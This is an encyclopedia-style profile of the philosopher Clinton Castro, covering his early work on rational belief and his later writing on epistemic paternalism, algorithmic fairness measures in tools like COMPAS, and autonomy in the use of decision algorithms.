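# Clinton Castro: career and work on algorithmic fairness, autonomy and the attention economy

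## Who is Clinton Castro, and how did he come to the ethics of technology?

Clinton Castro is a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who works on the ethics of data and information technology. Most of his writing is about decision algorithms and the attention economy. A decision algorithm uses data to predict something about a person, and the prediction informs a decision about that person, such as whether a bank gives her a loan or how high a court sets her bail. In the attention economy, people get online services in exchange for their attention, which the services then sell to advertisers. Much of his work on both topics is about autonomy, which at minimum means the ability to set and pursue one's own goals. He started out in formal epistemology, which uses mathematical tools to study what it is rational to believe.

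### Career

Castro received a BA in philosophy from California State University, Long Beach, in 2010 and a PhD in philosophy from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2018, according to his profile at Madison's Information School, *Clinton Castro*. His public profiles do not include his dissertation title or adviser. By 2020 he was an assistant professor of philosophy at Florida International University (FIU) in Miami. His FIU staff page, also titled *Clinton Castro*, still listed epistemology "including formal" first among his research areas and information ethics last.

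By the fall of 2023, Castro was back in Madison, but in a different department from the one where he trained. L&S Magazine's *Just One Byte*, published that season, introduced him as an assistant professor in the Information School. His own page, *Clinton Castro*, also lists an affiliate professorship in philosophy. The University of Wisconsin–Madison philosophy department's profile, also titled *Clinton Castro*, still listed him as an assistant professor in August 2026. He teaches a course called Data and Algorithms: Ethics and Policy.

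### The early work on rational belief

Permissivists think that two perfectly rational people can look at the same evidence and come to different conclusions. Impermissivists think that a body of evidence allows at most one rational attitude to any claim. In *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?*, Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2023) counted more than 80 papers on the dispute.

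Suppose two historians, Ana and Ben, study the same archive to work out whether a letter is genuine. Ana ends up 60 percent confident that it is, and Ben 75 percent. Neither has overlooked anything or made an obvious mistake. Most people will feel that both are being reasonable, and permissivists rely on that feeling. Impermissivists have a clever way to accommodate it. They can say that the evidence may be too loose to support any single number, and that it instead supports one broad attitude covering the whole range from 60 to 75, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. On this view, only that attitude is rational, and 60 and 75 both seem reasonable because they fall within its range.

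In *The imprecise impermissivist's dilemma* (2019), written while both were at Madison, Castro and Casey Hart concluded that this reply "leads to an indefensible epistemology". The impermissivist wanted to explain the intuition that the historians, Ana and Ben, had each reasoned well. But if the evidence requires the broad attitude, neither of them did, because each settled on a sharp number where only a range would do.

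Choosing the endpoints of the range is also a problem. Two careful people could disagree about whether it should run from 60 to 75 or from 58 to 77, and both could seem reasonable. In *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, Carr (2019) made the related objection that imprecise credences in general face the same worries about arbitrariness that philosophers introduced them to solve.

None of this refutes impermissivism. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, a later defense of a related view, includes the broad-attitude reply as one option and refers readers to Castro and Hart for criticism of it. But the impermissivist can also say that Ana and Ben did not share their evidence (perhaps Ben once handled a forgery that Ana never saw), or that one of them made a mistake. If Castro and Hart's argument works, it rules out the most conciliatory of the three replies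 and leaves the two on which the permissivist is wrong about the case.

Castro wrote his other early paper, *Ideal Counterpart Theorizing and the Accuracy Argument for Probabilism* (2018), with Olav Benjamin Vassend, according to Philosophie.ch's *Clinton Castro* page. It concerns the accuracy argument for probabilism, the view that a rational person's degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. Suppose a forecaster is 60 percent confident of rain and also 60 percent confident of no rain, when the two should add up to 100. If we score her by squared distance from the truth, her penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Had she put 50 percent on each, it would have been 0.50, so she could have known in advance that she was doing worse than necessary. Defenders of the argument generalize this, claiming that any set of confidence levels that breaks the laws of probability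 has an alternative that is closer to the truth whatever happens.

### The turn to technology

The two careers overlapped. The paper with Hart appeared in a 2019 issue of the journal *Synthese*, but its copyright date is 2017. Florida International University's *Castro, Clinton* lists a workshop paper, "Algorithms, bias, and the importance of agency", in 2018, the same year as the paper on probabilism and the doctorate. By 2019 he had published on machine bias and the sale of consumer scores.

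Castro does not seem to have published an account of why he changed fields. The closest thing is a reporter's account in a 2020 university profile, FIU News' *Big data and the rise of the philosopher*. It describes two Florida cases that Castro discussed in his 2019 paper on machine bias. A computer program gave a high risk rating to two young Black suspects who had tried to steal a bicycle and a scooter. It gave a low rating to a white man who had stolen power tools from a Home Depot and already had convictions for armed robbery. The higher scores meant higher bond. The white man stole again and went to prison, while the other two completed probation and stayed out of trouble. The reporter writes that this "got Castro thinking more" about bias in machines, which suggests that he was already thinking about it.

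Two cases cannot show that a program is biased, since any system that predicts human behavior will be badly wrong about some people. The reporter's stronger evidence is that the program wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants.

The program was COMPAS, commercial software that some US courts consult on bail and sentencing. It scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend on a scale from 1 to 10, which courts read as low, medium or high risk. The score is based on the defendant's criminal record and the answers to a long questionnaire about matters such as work, housing, drug use and the arrests of friends and family. Race is not among the questions. The judge still makes the decision, which is why a decision algorithm is defined as informing a decision rather than making one.

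### Evidence, belief and the news feed

The link between Castro's earlier and later work is clearest in *Epistemic Paternalism Online*, a book chapter on Facebook (Castro, Pham and Rubel 2020). It begins with a Michigan voter who believed that the Mueller Report contained nothing negative about President Trump until she attended a town hall more than a month after the report came out. Castro and his co-authors ask about the systems that supplied her evidence, whereas an epistemologist would normally ask whether she had reasoned well from it. They think many people now live in epistemic bubbles, which are social structures, such as heavily personalized news feeds, that leave out relevant sources of information. This raises the question of whether a company may burst someone's bubble without asking them.

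Their test case is Click-Gap, a measure Facebook announced in April 2019. Click-Gap compares the traffic a website gets from Facebook with the traffic it gets from the internet at large. If a site draws many visitors from Facebook and hardly any from elsewhere, its content is probably poor, so Facebook ranks its posts lower in the news feed.

They judge the measure by an idea borrowed from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that a change is permissible if it exposes nobody to treatment they could reasonably reject. They apply it to two earlier Facebook decisions. In 2018 the company cut off a tool that let outside apps read users' events, because apps were getting private information about people who had never agreed to it. Some users lost a calendar feature, but the loss was small and there was a good reason for it, so nobody could reasonably reject it. In 2012 Facebook filtered cheerful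 or gloomy posts out of the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, without telling them, to see whether moods spread. Castro and his co-authors think this was wrong mainly because it used people in a way they had no chance to consent to, and for little more than curiosity.

They argue that Facebook can't defend itself here by saying everyone knows companies test different versions of their websites. In ordinary testing, each version is a candidate for the real site, but these users got a deliberately defective one.

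They think Click-Gap passes the test. Facebook was open about it, it does not harm users, and it does not use them, because using someone means intending her participation to serve your end. Their argument about autonomy relies on a fuller account than the minimal one. On this account, a person is autonomous when the beliefs and desires that direct her are her own, meaning that she could endorse them on reflection and they were not just imposed from outside. Someone who fears vaccines because a fabricated story looked like news does not hold that belief in this way, since most people want their beliefs to be accurate. Keeping the story away from her therefore protects her autonomy. People who publish fake news can still post and argue for their causes, though they lose some reach because their method subverted other people's autonomy.

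They call Click-Gap paternalistic even though they have just argued that it does not interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy. The standard definition of paternalism, from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, requires such interference, but they drop that condition because of an example from Shane Ryan. A mother buys her newly independent son a smoke alarm without asking him, knowing that he would say no. Her act is plainly paternalistic, though it does not interfere with his liberty. On the revised definition, a person acts with epistemic paternalism when she acts regardless of what she takes the other person's wishes to be, and does so just because she judges that it will or may leave him better off as a knower. "Better off" means better on at least one measure, such as the ratio of his true beliefs to his false ones, and worse on none.

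The revised definition makes the conclusion easier to reach. Many people object to paternalism because it interferes with them, so they have little reason to object to paternalism that doesn't interfere. Castro and his co-authors more or less accept this. They advise asking how a policy affects well-being, autonomy and freedom instead of whether it is paternalistic.

The chapter is weaker on effects. Their figure for how well such policies work comes from a study of a 2016 ban on advertisements that contained or promoted fake news, after which the sharing of fake news on Facebook fell by roughly 75 percent, but banning an ad is different from moving a post down a feed. They also weigh the claims of only two groups, users and purveyors of fake news. Because Click-Gap measures traffic rather than truth, an honest local newsletter whose readers all arrive through Facebook could also lose its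 audience, and its editor seems to have a better complaint than anyone the chapter considers.

They concede that light measures may burst bubbles but probably will not break up echo chambers, whose members have learned to distrust outside sources. The next year, in *Epistemic Paternalism and Social Media*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) again defended paternalistic interventions in some cases.

### Collaborators

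Castro writes most of his work with co-authors, many of whom have ties to Madison. Alan Rubel holds posts there in the Information School and the Center for Law, Society & Justice, so Castro's move in effect made him the colleague of an established co-author. Adam Pham was in the California Institute of Technology's humanities and social science division when the three wrote about Facebook. The three also published *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), a book on what the users of decision algorithms owe to the people they judge. Pham and Castro also wrote "Is the Attention Economy Noxious?" (2020).

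Timothy Aylsworth, an associate professor at Florida International University, specializes in Immanuel Kant and wrote his own dissertation on Kant at Madison, according to the university's *Tim Aylsworth* page. He and Castro wrote two papers on duties concerning digital technology, in 2021 and 2022, and the book *Kantian Ethics and the Attention Economy* (2024). Castro was drawing on this work when he told L&S Magazine's readers that people who lunge for their phones each morning may be giving up authorship of their own lives.

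His other co-authors in philosophy have worked with him on fair machine learning, the study of how to define, detect and reduce wrongful bias in decision algorithms. He wrote "Egalitarian Machine Learning" (2023) with David O'Brien and Ben Schwan. He and Michele Loi wrote "The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness" (2023), a short reply to another philosopher's account of fairness. He wrote "What's Wrong with Machine Bias" (2019) and "Just Machines" (2022) alone.

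### Bias in opioid research

Castro also works with data scientists and addiction researchers on algorithmic bias in the treatment of opioid use disorder. The money comes from AIM-AHEAD, a consortium that the US National Institutes of Health funds to bring machine learning to bear on health disparities. Its list of awardees includes Laura Brandt of the City University of New York, his co-author on several papers. Another regular co-author, the biostatistician Gabriel Odom, is at FIU and runs a related project there on racial bias in the outcomes of opioid trials, according to Florida International University's *Gabriel J. Odom* page. (FIU's automated list also credits Castro with a 2019 study of the global burden of cancer and a paper on fatigue in older people. Those probably belong to somebody else.)

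Before the group could study fairness, it had to deal with researchers' disagreement about what counts as successful treatment. In *Empirically contrasting urine drug screening-based opioid use disorder treatment outcome definitions*, Brandt, Odom and colleagues (2024) applied 61 definitions of success from influential trials to the same 2,492 records from three large studies. The definitions fell into three clusters. Eight ignored missed urine tests, which can inflate the success rate. For example, a patient who gives ten clean samples and then misses ten tests is 100 percent clean if the missed tests are left out, but 50 percent clean if they count as positive. Ten other definitions were very strict and relied heavily on a brief period or a single visit. The remaining 43 avoided both extremes. Brandt and colleagues recommend that trials include missed tests in the calculation and not let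 one positive result after a period of abstinence determine whether treatment succeeded.

This matters for decision algorithms because a model that predicts "relapse" learns whichever definition its makers chose. *From Clinical Trials to Real-World Impact* (Odom, Brandt and colleagues, 2025), which Castro co-wrote, introduced software to check whether that choice brings bias. The software repeats an existing model's task, forecasting whether a patient in treatment will return to opioid use, under eight definitions of the outcome. It then builds training groups with more or fewer minority patients, using propensity score matching, a method for pairing people who are alike in other recorded respects, according to the DAB Pipeline's *References* page. If the model gets worse as the minority share goes up, the researchers take that as evidence of bias.

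Someone still has to decide which differences in performance are unfair, and to whom. The team put such questions to an advisory board. *Engaging an advisory board in discussions about the ethical relevance* (Brandt, Au and colleagues, 2025), which Castro co-wrote, discusses the difficulties the team had and the strategies it developed to find a common language with the board, so that the research would reflect the values of the people it affects.

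## When is an algorithm's judgment of a person unfair?

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made the software, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. About the same share of Black and white defendants labeled high risk went on to reoffend, so a judge could read the label the same way for both groups.

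ProPublica and Northpointe both had their facts right, as Castro pointed out in *Just Machines* (2022), but they disagreed about which numbers matter. ProPublica relied on error parity, which requires error rates to be equal across groups. Castro's earlier papers call this classification parity. ProPublica's main figure was the false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend whom the software had predicted would. Northpointe relied on predictive parity, which requires a given prediction to be right equally often in every group. Calibration applies the same requirement to each score.

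Usually no tool can meet both standards. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and that 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. A tool flags 80 percent of the future reoffenders in each group, which is 40 people in A and 16 in B. If 80 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend, it must flag 50 people in A and 20 in B. That includes 10 people in A and 4 in B who will not reoffend. Group A has 50 people who will not reoffend and group B has 80, so the false positive rate is 20 percent in A and 5 percent in B.

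The general formula shows where the gap comes from. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, t the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and v the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Then:

false positive rate = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

If t and v are the same in both groups, the false positive rate can differ only because p does. The makers could lower group A's false positive rate to 5 percent without changing what a flag means, but the tool would then catch only 20 percent of A's reoffenders instead of 80, making the false negative rates very unequal. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) and Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) proved versions of this result. The conflict disappears only if the tool makes no mistakes or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and neither is true in the courts. Castro told FIU News, "Sometimes we must choose one over the other."

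### Judgments that fit the evidence

Castro's first paper on the subject, *What's Wrong with Machine Bias* (2019), discusses the two Florida bail cases. One of the young suspects whom COMPAS rated high risk was 18 and had a few juvenile misdemeanors but no adult convictions. She scored 8 out of 10, according to a teaching case from WDI Publishing. The man who stole the power tools was rated low risk and later faced 30 felony counts.

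If COMPAS were just a bad predictor, the complaint would be that the courts relied on poor evidence. Castro asks about a harder case, in which the evidence supports the software's judgments well, but the judgments reproduce patterns of past discrimination because the historical data contain those patterns. An account of what is wrong with these judgments would be too broad if it condemned every statistical inference about people. A doctor who screens older patients more often for cancer also judges individuals by their group, and few people object.

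This is a natural puzzle for someone trained in epistemology. If a belief only has to fit the evidence, a well-supported belief about a defendant cannot be criticized. Some philosophers reply that a belief can wrong the person it is about, or that we need more evidence when a mistake would do moral harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* raises a similar question about whether data scientists owe people only accurate and representative data, or must also worry about accurate data that perpetuate unfairness.

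Later writers cite Castro's paper, along with one by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, for the position that unequal error rates, but not failures of calibration, are evidence of unfairness. On this view, the problem with COMPAS appears in how its errors are distributed across groups, and a single score can be reasonable given the evidence even if the system that produced it is unfair. The view gives no reason to call the doctor unfair. It also relies heavily on error rates, to which Castro soon gave less weight.

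### Impartial rules and unfair aims

In *Just Machines*, Castro argues that error parity is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Suppose a court has a limited number of vouchers for free anger management counseling and gives them to defendants at high risk of violence. Men commit more violent crimes, so an accurate, calibrated tool will wrongly flag harmless men more often than harmless women. But these men only get an offer they can decline, which hardly seems unfair.

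Now suppose the court uses the tool to deny bail instead of to offer counseling, and the tool's designers insist on equal false positive rates for men and women. They equalize the rates by lowering the threshold for classifying a woman as dangerous. The tool now satisfies error parity, but the court jails some harmless women just to make women's false positive rate match men's.

He thinks calibration does no better. He imagines a tool called ASTROLABE whose ratings mean the same for both racial groups, because police rearrest 20 percent of the people it rates low and 80 percent of those it rates high in each group. Among defendants who are not rearrested, it rated a third of the Black defendants high, compared with a ninth of the white defendants. (The paper gives these as 2/15 and 1/15 of each whole group, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.) If police arrest Black people more often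 for crimes that both groups commit equally, ASTROLABE will overestimate how many Black defendants reoffend and still pass as calibrated, because its makers check it against arrests. A second imagined tool, SEXTANT, corrects for the policing. It fails the calibration test, since police will rearrest more of its low-risk Black defendants than of its low-risk white defendants, but it is surely fairer.

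The third measure is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A prediction about a person is fair in this sense if it would have been the same had their protected attributes been different. Protected attributes are traits, such as race or gender, that decisions are usually not allowed to depend on. To apply the measure, we need a causal model of how these traits affect everything else. We change the person's race or gender in the model, hold fixed whatever race and gender do not influence, and see whether the prediction changes.

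Castro's counterexample is an internship that requires Spanish. Every applicant had the chance to study it, and a reliable test identifies those who are fluent. A Hispanic applicant who never took the class passes because her family speaks Spanish at home. Had she not been Hispanic, she would have failed, so the test is counterfactually unfair, but it still seems a perfectly good way to choose an intern who speaks Spanish.

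Castro thinks all three measures fail because they track only formal fairness, the equal and impartial application of a rule, and the rule itself may be unfair. "Mark as high risk whoever would be rearrested" is an unfair rule in a town with uneven policing, even if a program applies it impartially.

Castro suggests treating the measures as warning signs instead. When a calibrated system has unequal error rates, the groups must differ in how often they have the predicted trait, and someone should find out why. If the system's mistakes also burden people who are already worse off, that is a serious concern. He thinks we also have to ask case by case whether the system's aim is justified, using moral and political philosophy as well as statistics. He admits that this work will be large and messy. The approach offers little guidance to a court that must decide within a month whether to approve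 a tool, though a court that relied on a misleading number would be no better off.

Brian Hedden disagrees about calibration. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin with a known bias. An algorithm predicts heads for exactly those people whose coins favor heads, regardless of room. This algorithm is perfectly fair, but if one room has more coins that favor heads, it can violate nearly all the usual statistical criteria, including equal false positive rates. Calibration within groups is the exception, and Hedden concludes that none of the other criteria is necessary for fairness.

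Hedden and Castro therefore agree about error parity but disagree about SEXTANT. Hedden has a good reply here. SEXTANT's scores are miscalibrated against rearrests, but they might be calibrated against the crimes people actually commit. Both of Castro's cases against calibration depend on measuring the wrong thing. Castro could accept this and say that it was his point, because a calibration test doesn't check whether the right thing is being measured. In practice, courts have arrest records but no list of undetected crimes.

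### Different ideals in different places

"Egalitarian Machine Learning" (2023), which Castro wrote with David O'Brien and Ben Schwan, explains why no measure of fairness works everywhere. People who say "fair" may have any of several egalitarian ideals in mind, and which ideal applies depends on the facts of the situation and on deeper moral principles. A measure is appropriate if it tracks the ideal that applies. So people who disagree about fundamental moral principles can still agree on a measure for, say, college admissions, and a counterexample from hiring may not show that the measure fails for admissions.

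They then test pairs of ideals and measures. Formal equality of opportunity says that positions should be open to all applicants and go to the most qualified. An obvious way to check for this is to confirm that the system's input doesn't include anyone's race. In their Graduate School case, an admissions program passes this check. But its training data were heavily biased against a small minority, and other details in the applications reveal who belongs to it, so the program still throws out some of these applications because of group membership.

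Using a protected attribute can also help an employer judge applicants on their merits more accurately. Suppose the fear of confirming a stereotype makes members of a minority do worse on an aptitude test than their ability warrants. An employer who knows this can adjust their scores to better reflect their ability.

Castro and his co-authors reach the opposite verdict about another hiring case with the same arithmetic as COMPAS. Other employers discriminate against a minority, so many of its qualified members are still looking for work. An accurate test identifies about 95 percent of the qualified minority applicants but only 82 percent of the qualified majority applicants. They don't think this is unfair, because the difference comes from the test's accuracy and helps to undo an injustice without harming the worst off. They think COMPAS is unfair although its error rates differ for a similar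 reason, so error rates alone don't determine whether an algorithm is unfair.

They also consider two more demanding ideals. Substantive equality of opportunity adds that everyone must have had a sufficient chance to become qualified, and luck egalitarianism says that it is unfair for people to be worse off through no choice of their own. A policy can be counterfactually fair and still fail both ideals, even though counterfactual fairness screens out the effects of unchosen circumstances such as race. Suppose a law school favors applicants who took a pre-law course, and only one of two perfectly integrated local colleges offered the course in time. Race has no effect on who took it, so the policy is counterfactually fair, but students at the other college had no chance to take it.

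This shows that the measures are fallible, but fallible measures can still be useful. Doctors take temperatures even though a fever is neither necessary nor sufficient for an infection. A regulator needs to know how often each measure goes wrong in banks or courts, which the three authors say is an empirical question they leave open.

### A lottery for kidneys

In *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Sune Holm hoped to find one idea of fairness behind the competing measures. He drew on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. A person has a claim to a good when the reason to give it to them is a duty owed to them. Broome's examples include needs and debts of gratitude. When claims are equally strong, the theory requires treating them equally, as Christian Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*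 (2017).

This is impossible if two patients need the only available kidney. Throwing the kidney away would treat them equally, but it would be a terrible waste. Broome recommends a lottery, which gives each of them an equal chance and so provides a surrogate for fairness.

Holm thinks the statistical measures do something similar for people facing an algorithm. Defendants who will not reoffend have an equal claim to release, and equal false positive rates would give them an equal chance of it. On this view, the measures share one conception of fairness but rest on different accounts of what gives people their claims. Holm favors error parity because he thinks claims depend on how people actually turn out, not on what a program predicts about them.

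In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Castro and Loi object that a group's error rate is not any individual's chance of error. In the example of groups A and B, the false positive rate in A was 20 percent, but there may have been no harmless person in A with a 20 percent chance of being flagged. Most programs always give the same output for the same input, so once a defendant's record and questionnaire are entered, the chance of a false positive is either zero or one.

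Holm could answer that the same objection applies to lotteries. A lottery machine also obeys the laws of physics, so in that sense each patient's chance of the kidney was always zero or one. If lotteries are fair because nobody knows the outcome beforehand, perhaps algorithms are fair for the same reason.

But Castro and Loi have a second argument that doesn't depend on determinism. Imagine four groups of 100 people, and a system that gives some good to 70 of the Black men, 30 of the Black women, 30 of the white men and 70 of the white women. Men and women receive it at the same rate, 100 out of 200, and so do Black and white people. A Black woman would be right not to feel reassured by this, because equal rates for broad groups can hide very unequal prospects within them. This is a serious problem for Holm's reading even if we define chances more loosely. Holm does not seem to have published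 a reply.

### Two ways to repair the argument

Castro has worked on two replacements for Holm's account. He and Loi proposed the first in *The Representative Individuals Approach to Fair Machine Learning*, inspired by the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls judged social institutions by how they treat representative people in various social positions, rather than by how every actual person fares. Castro and Loi likewise treat an error rate as the chance of error for a hypothetical person who represents a social role, such as a man who would repay a loan. In their view, we owe it to the actual man that his representative has an appropriate chance of getting a loan.

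They concede that this is less intuitive than other approaches. A man whose loan application never had a chance may wonder why he should care about an imaginary borrower's prospects. Someone also has to choose the roles, and if "Black woman" is not among them, the problem with the four groups returns.

Castro developed the second on his own. In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, which appeared online in December 2024, he keeps Broome's theory but drops the idea that error rates are chances. The outcomes of a kidney lottery may be fixed in advance whether it is honest or rigged to favor patients with a friend at the hospital. The honest lottery is fair because nobody lost for lack of such a friend. We can check this by asking whether any of the losers would have won with one.

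He applies this to a law school that admits applicants if their predicted first-year grade average is at least 3.7. The program predicts 3.8 for a white man with a college average of 3.5 and an admission test score of 150, so he gets in. Suppose he rates 7.5 out of 10 for both capability and conscientiousness. According to the causal model, the obstacles faced by a Black woman with the same ratings would have lowered her college average to 3.0 and her test score to 145. The program predicts 3.5 for her, so the school turns her down. If capability and conscientiousness are all that give anyone a claim to a place, the two have equal claims, and the school has treated them differently because of race and gender.

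Castro also wants to account for differences in the strength of people's claims, which the parity measures ignore. In a simple lottery, we could give two tickets to people whose claims are twice as strong. Even if the result is determined, these people win in more of the ways things could easily have gone. He suggests judging algorithms similarly, by how easily a person could have succeeded. Suppose a school counts each applicant's two best admission tests out of three, and that errors in the scores are random. A good applicant it rejects was unlucky and could easily have got in. A school that went by parents' education might be just as accurate overall, but the good applicants it rejected would have been rejected in almost any nearby situation. A group-level figure may therefore not distinguish the two schools.

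The two repairs lead to different conclusions about groups A and B. On the first, the gap between 20 and 5 percent is itself unfair if we accept the roles and think that harmless people in both groups should have the same prospects. On the second, the gap is a reason to investigate whether the tool is responding to race or to something else that it shouldn't. The second repair is closer to *Just Machines*, where Castro had already called the measures useful for detecting unfairness. It is also harder to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a defendant had they been of another race. Castro acknowledges that detection will be indirect and inexact.

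### Does this fit his earlier criticism?

Castro rejected counterfactual fairness in 2022, then built an account around it two years later. The Spanish internship example shows how the two positions can be compatible. An applicant's claim to the internship depends on whether she speaks Spanish. If she would not have spoken it had she not been Hispanic, then changing her ethnicity also changes her claim, and a different result is not unfair. Castro says in the later paper that protected attributes can sometimes be relevant to claims, which is consistent with this explanation.

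But he needs to redefine counterparts as people with equal claims. In the law school example, two people are counterparts if they match in everything that race and gender do not influence. By that definition, the Spanish speaker's counterpart is someone who doesn't speak Spanish, and the test again counts as unfair. He calls his current definition highly simplified, and the change fits the rest of the paper.

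*Just Machines* gives a second, more awkward case: SUNDIAL, an invented tool that flags defendants who are both mischievous and knowledgeable about the law. Race affects neither trait, so the tool is counterfactually fair. But because of where the police patrol, the only defendants with legal knowledge it assesses are Black, so all the innocent people it flags are Black.

The later account can classify SUNDIAL as unfair because knowing the law has nothing to do with a person's claim to go free. In 2022, though, Castro objected to the burden on Black defendants, especially when the court could have used another tool that spread its errors more evenly. SUNDIAL would be just as unfair on the later account if half of the innocent people it flagged were white. Perhaps that is right, but the account then omits the unequal burden that was part of his complaint about COMPAS.

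So the two papers are compatible if a theory of claims mostly determines which judgments are unfair. Broome doesn't offer a general theory of claims, and Castro leaves the question aside. The original dispute was more or less about whether a defendant has a claim not to be judged by arrests that resulted from uneven policing.

Other philosophers have tried simpler approaches. Loi makes another proposal with Herlitz and Heidari in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. They compare people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes, and call a decision rule unfair if those people's prospects differ. This also requires someone to specify those features. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* recommends starting from our existing views on discrimination in the job market. It tentatively allows violations of calibration in some cases where the groups' underlying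 rates differ, which puts it nearer to Castro than to Hedden on that point, but it does not endorse error parity either.

Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, objects more broadly that most research in the field leaves too much out by treating unfairness as the unequal distribution of goods and opportunities. "Egalitarian Machine Learning" itself opens with an example that seems to support her. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google's advertising service was more likely to show ads hinting at an arrest record when people searched for names given mostly to Black babies. Such an ad is insulting even if no employer sees it, and it is hard to say which good the person with the name had a claim to.

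## What do the users of decision algorithms owe the people they judge?

In February 2013, Michael Vang fired a shotgun twice from a stolen car into a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Soon afterward he and Eric Loomis crashed the car into a snowbank and ran. Loomis said he had joined Vang only after the shooting, and he pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. Under the plea deal, the judge could still take the more serious allegations as true. The judge also had a report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three measures. The report included a warning against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be, but the prosecutor urged the court to use them anyway. The judge cited them and gave Loomis two consecutive prison terms.

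It is hard to say how the software affected Loomis. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) point out in *Some Cases, Some Ground Clearing* that he had a violent record and might have received the same sentence without the software. He is also white, so the higher rate of false alarms for Black defendants did not hurt him. The three still think the court wronged him. They start from this claim in their book *Algorithms and Autonomy* and argue that using a decision algorithm can be wrong even when the algorithm is neither biased nor harmful, because its users can fail to respect others as autonomous.

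The book's other main cases are about schoolteachers. A value-added model uses students' test scores to estimate how much each teacher contributed to their progress. In Tennessee, about half of teachers taught subjects the state did not test, so their schools rated them partly on the whole school's average results. Teresa Wagner taught physical education and Jennifer Braeuner taught art. In 2013–14 their schools' results fell from the best possible score to the worst. Classroom observers still rated both women excellent, but Wagner lost her bonus and Braeuner could not be considered for tenure. In Houston, the school district aimed to remove 85 percent of the teachers a similar model rated ineffective. It refused to correct mistakes in a teacher's score because each score depended on all the others, so correcting one would have meant paying to rerun the whole analysis.

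The 2021 book deliberately keeps to systems like these, leaving aside "ghosts in machines that have not yet begun to haunt us". Castro's later article "The bi-level ethical matrix and near-term AI" similarly focuses on systems already in use, such as those for credit scoring or predictive policing, which he calls near-term AI. Choosing this subject does not commit him to any view about the risks of more advanced AI.

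### What autonomy requires

The book combines two accounts of autonomy. One, from the philosopher John Christman, requires competence and authenticity. A competent person can act on her values and think critically about them. Authenticity means that reflecting on where her values came from would not alienate her from them, a condition similar to the one in the chapter on Facebook.

Marina Oshana thinks Christman's conditions leave out a person's circumstances. She imagines a woman who happily defers to her husband on every important matter. The woman has thought about her life and likes it, but she has none of the skills or connections she would need to change it. The woman meets Christman's conditions, but Oshana denies that she is autonomous, because someone else controls how she lives.

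Rubel and colleagues don't choose between the two accounts, since the same treatment is usually wrong on both. They use New York City to illustrate Oshana's concern. Police there stopped people on the street more than 4.4 million times between 2004 and 2012. Most stops were short, and police found no weapon in 98.5 percent of the frisks. But a man who knows that officers may stop him at any time, for no good reason, depends on their goodwill even on days when they leave him alone. A decision algorithm can put people in a similar position without changing anything they believe or want.

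### What people could reasonably endorse

The book's third chapter, *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, proposes a test, based on autonomy, for judging algorithms. It is permissible to subject people to an algorithm only if principles that each of them could reasonably endorse would allow it. People can endorse a principle because it fits their own values or because it is a fair way of living together. A bad teacher could therefore reasonably endorse a system that gets her fired, if it identifies bad teachers fairly.

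The chapter covers how reliable the system is, whether it judges people on matters they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether it burdens some people more than others without justification.

Value-added models do badly on all four. The American Statistical Association found that, in most studies, teachers account for only 1 to 14 percent of the variation in test scores. Even a model that measured learning perfectly could give a teacher a low score for something that isn't her responsibility. Suppose two teachers get low scores, one because she set the wrong work and the other because her classroom has no working air-conditioning. The second could reasonably object, because no school should expect her to repair the air-conditioner herself, even if she could. Wagner and Braeuner have an even simpler objection, since their scores reflected lessons that other people taught. The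 model may also have favored math teachers over English teachers throughout Tennessee.

The stakes affect how much the other faults matter. Teachers might accept a fairly unreliable model if their school gave them their scores privately, as feedback. It is therefore odd that the chapter later calls its criteria necessary conditions. They work better as considerations to weigh against each other, although the chapter gives no rule for weighing them.

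In Loomis's case, the chapter considers COMPAS moderately reliable, with an accuracy of about 68 percent in a study by researchers linked to its maker. The chapter's main objection is about responsibility, because the questionnaire asks how old defendants were when their parents separated and whether a parent ever had a drug or alcohol problem. The stakes are also as high as they get in Wisconsin, where prison is the harshest punishment. A defendant might well endorse the same scores if officials used them to decide who gets drug treatment or help with housing, as the makers intended.

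Loomis complained that COMPAS took his gender into account. Castro and his co-authors side with the court, because men commit some crimes more often and a tool that ignored gender could overestimate the risk that women pose. But Loomis is no more responsible for being a man than for his parents' separation. They acknowledge this difficulty in a footnote and leave it to a theory of criminal law.

The fourth consideration, relative burden, counts against COMPAS because of its effect on Black defendants. The authors use two imaginary tools to show that an uneven burden matters in itself. The first resembles ASTROLABE, the tool in *Just Machines* that wrongly flags Black defendants more often because of biased policing. The second is used in a place where the police don't discriminate, and its error rate is as high for white defendants as for Black ones. The second tool is worse for white defendants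 and no better for Black ones, yet the first seems more objectionable.

But the second case also removes the discriminatory policing, which could explain this reaction by itself. To isolate the effect of the burden, we would have to keep the biased police and have the tool wrongly flag more white people, which hardly seems better.

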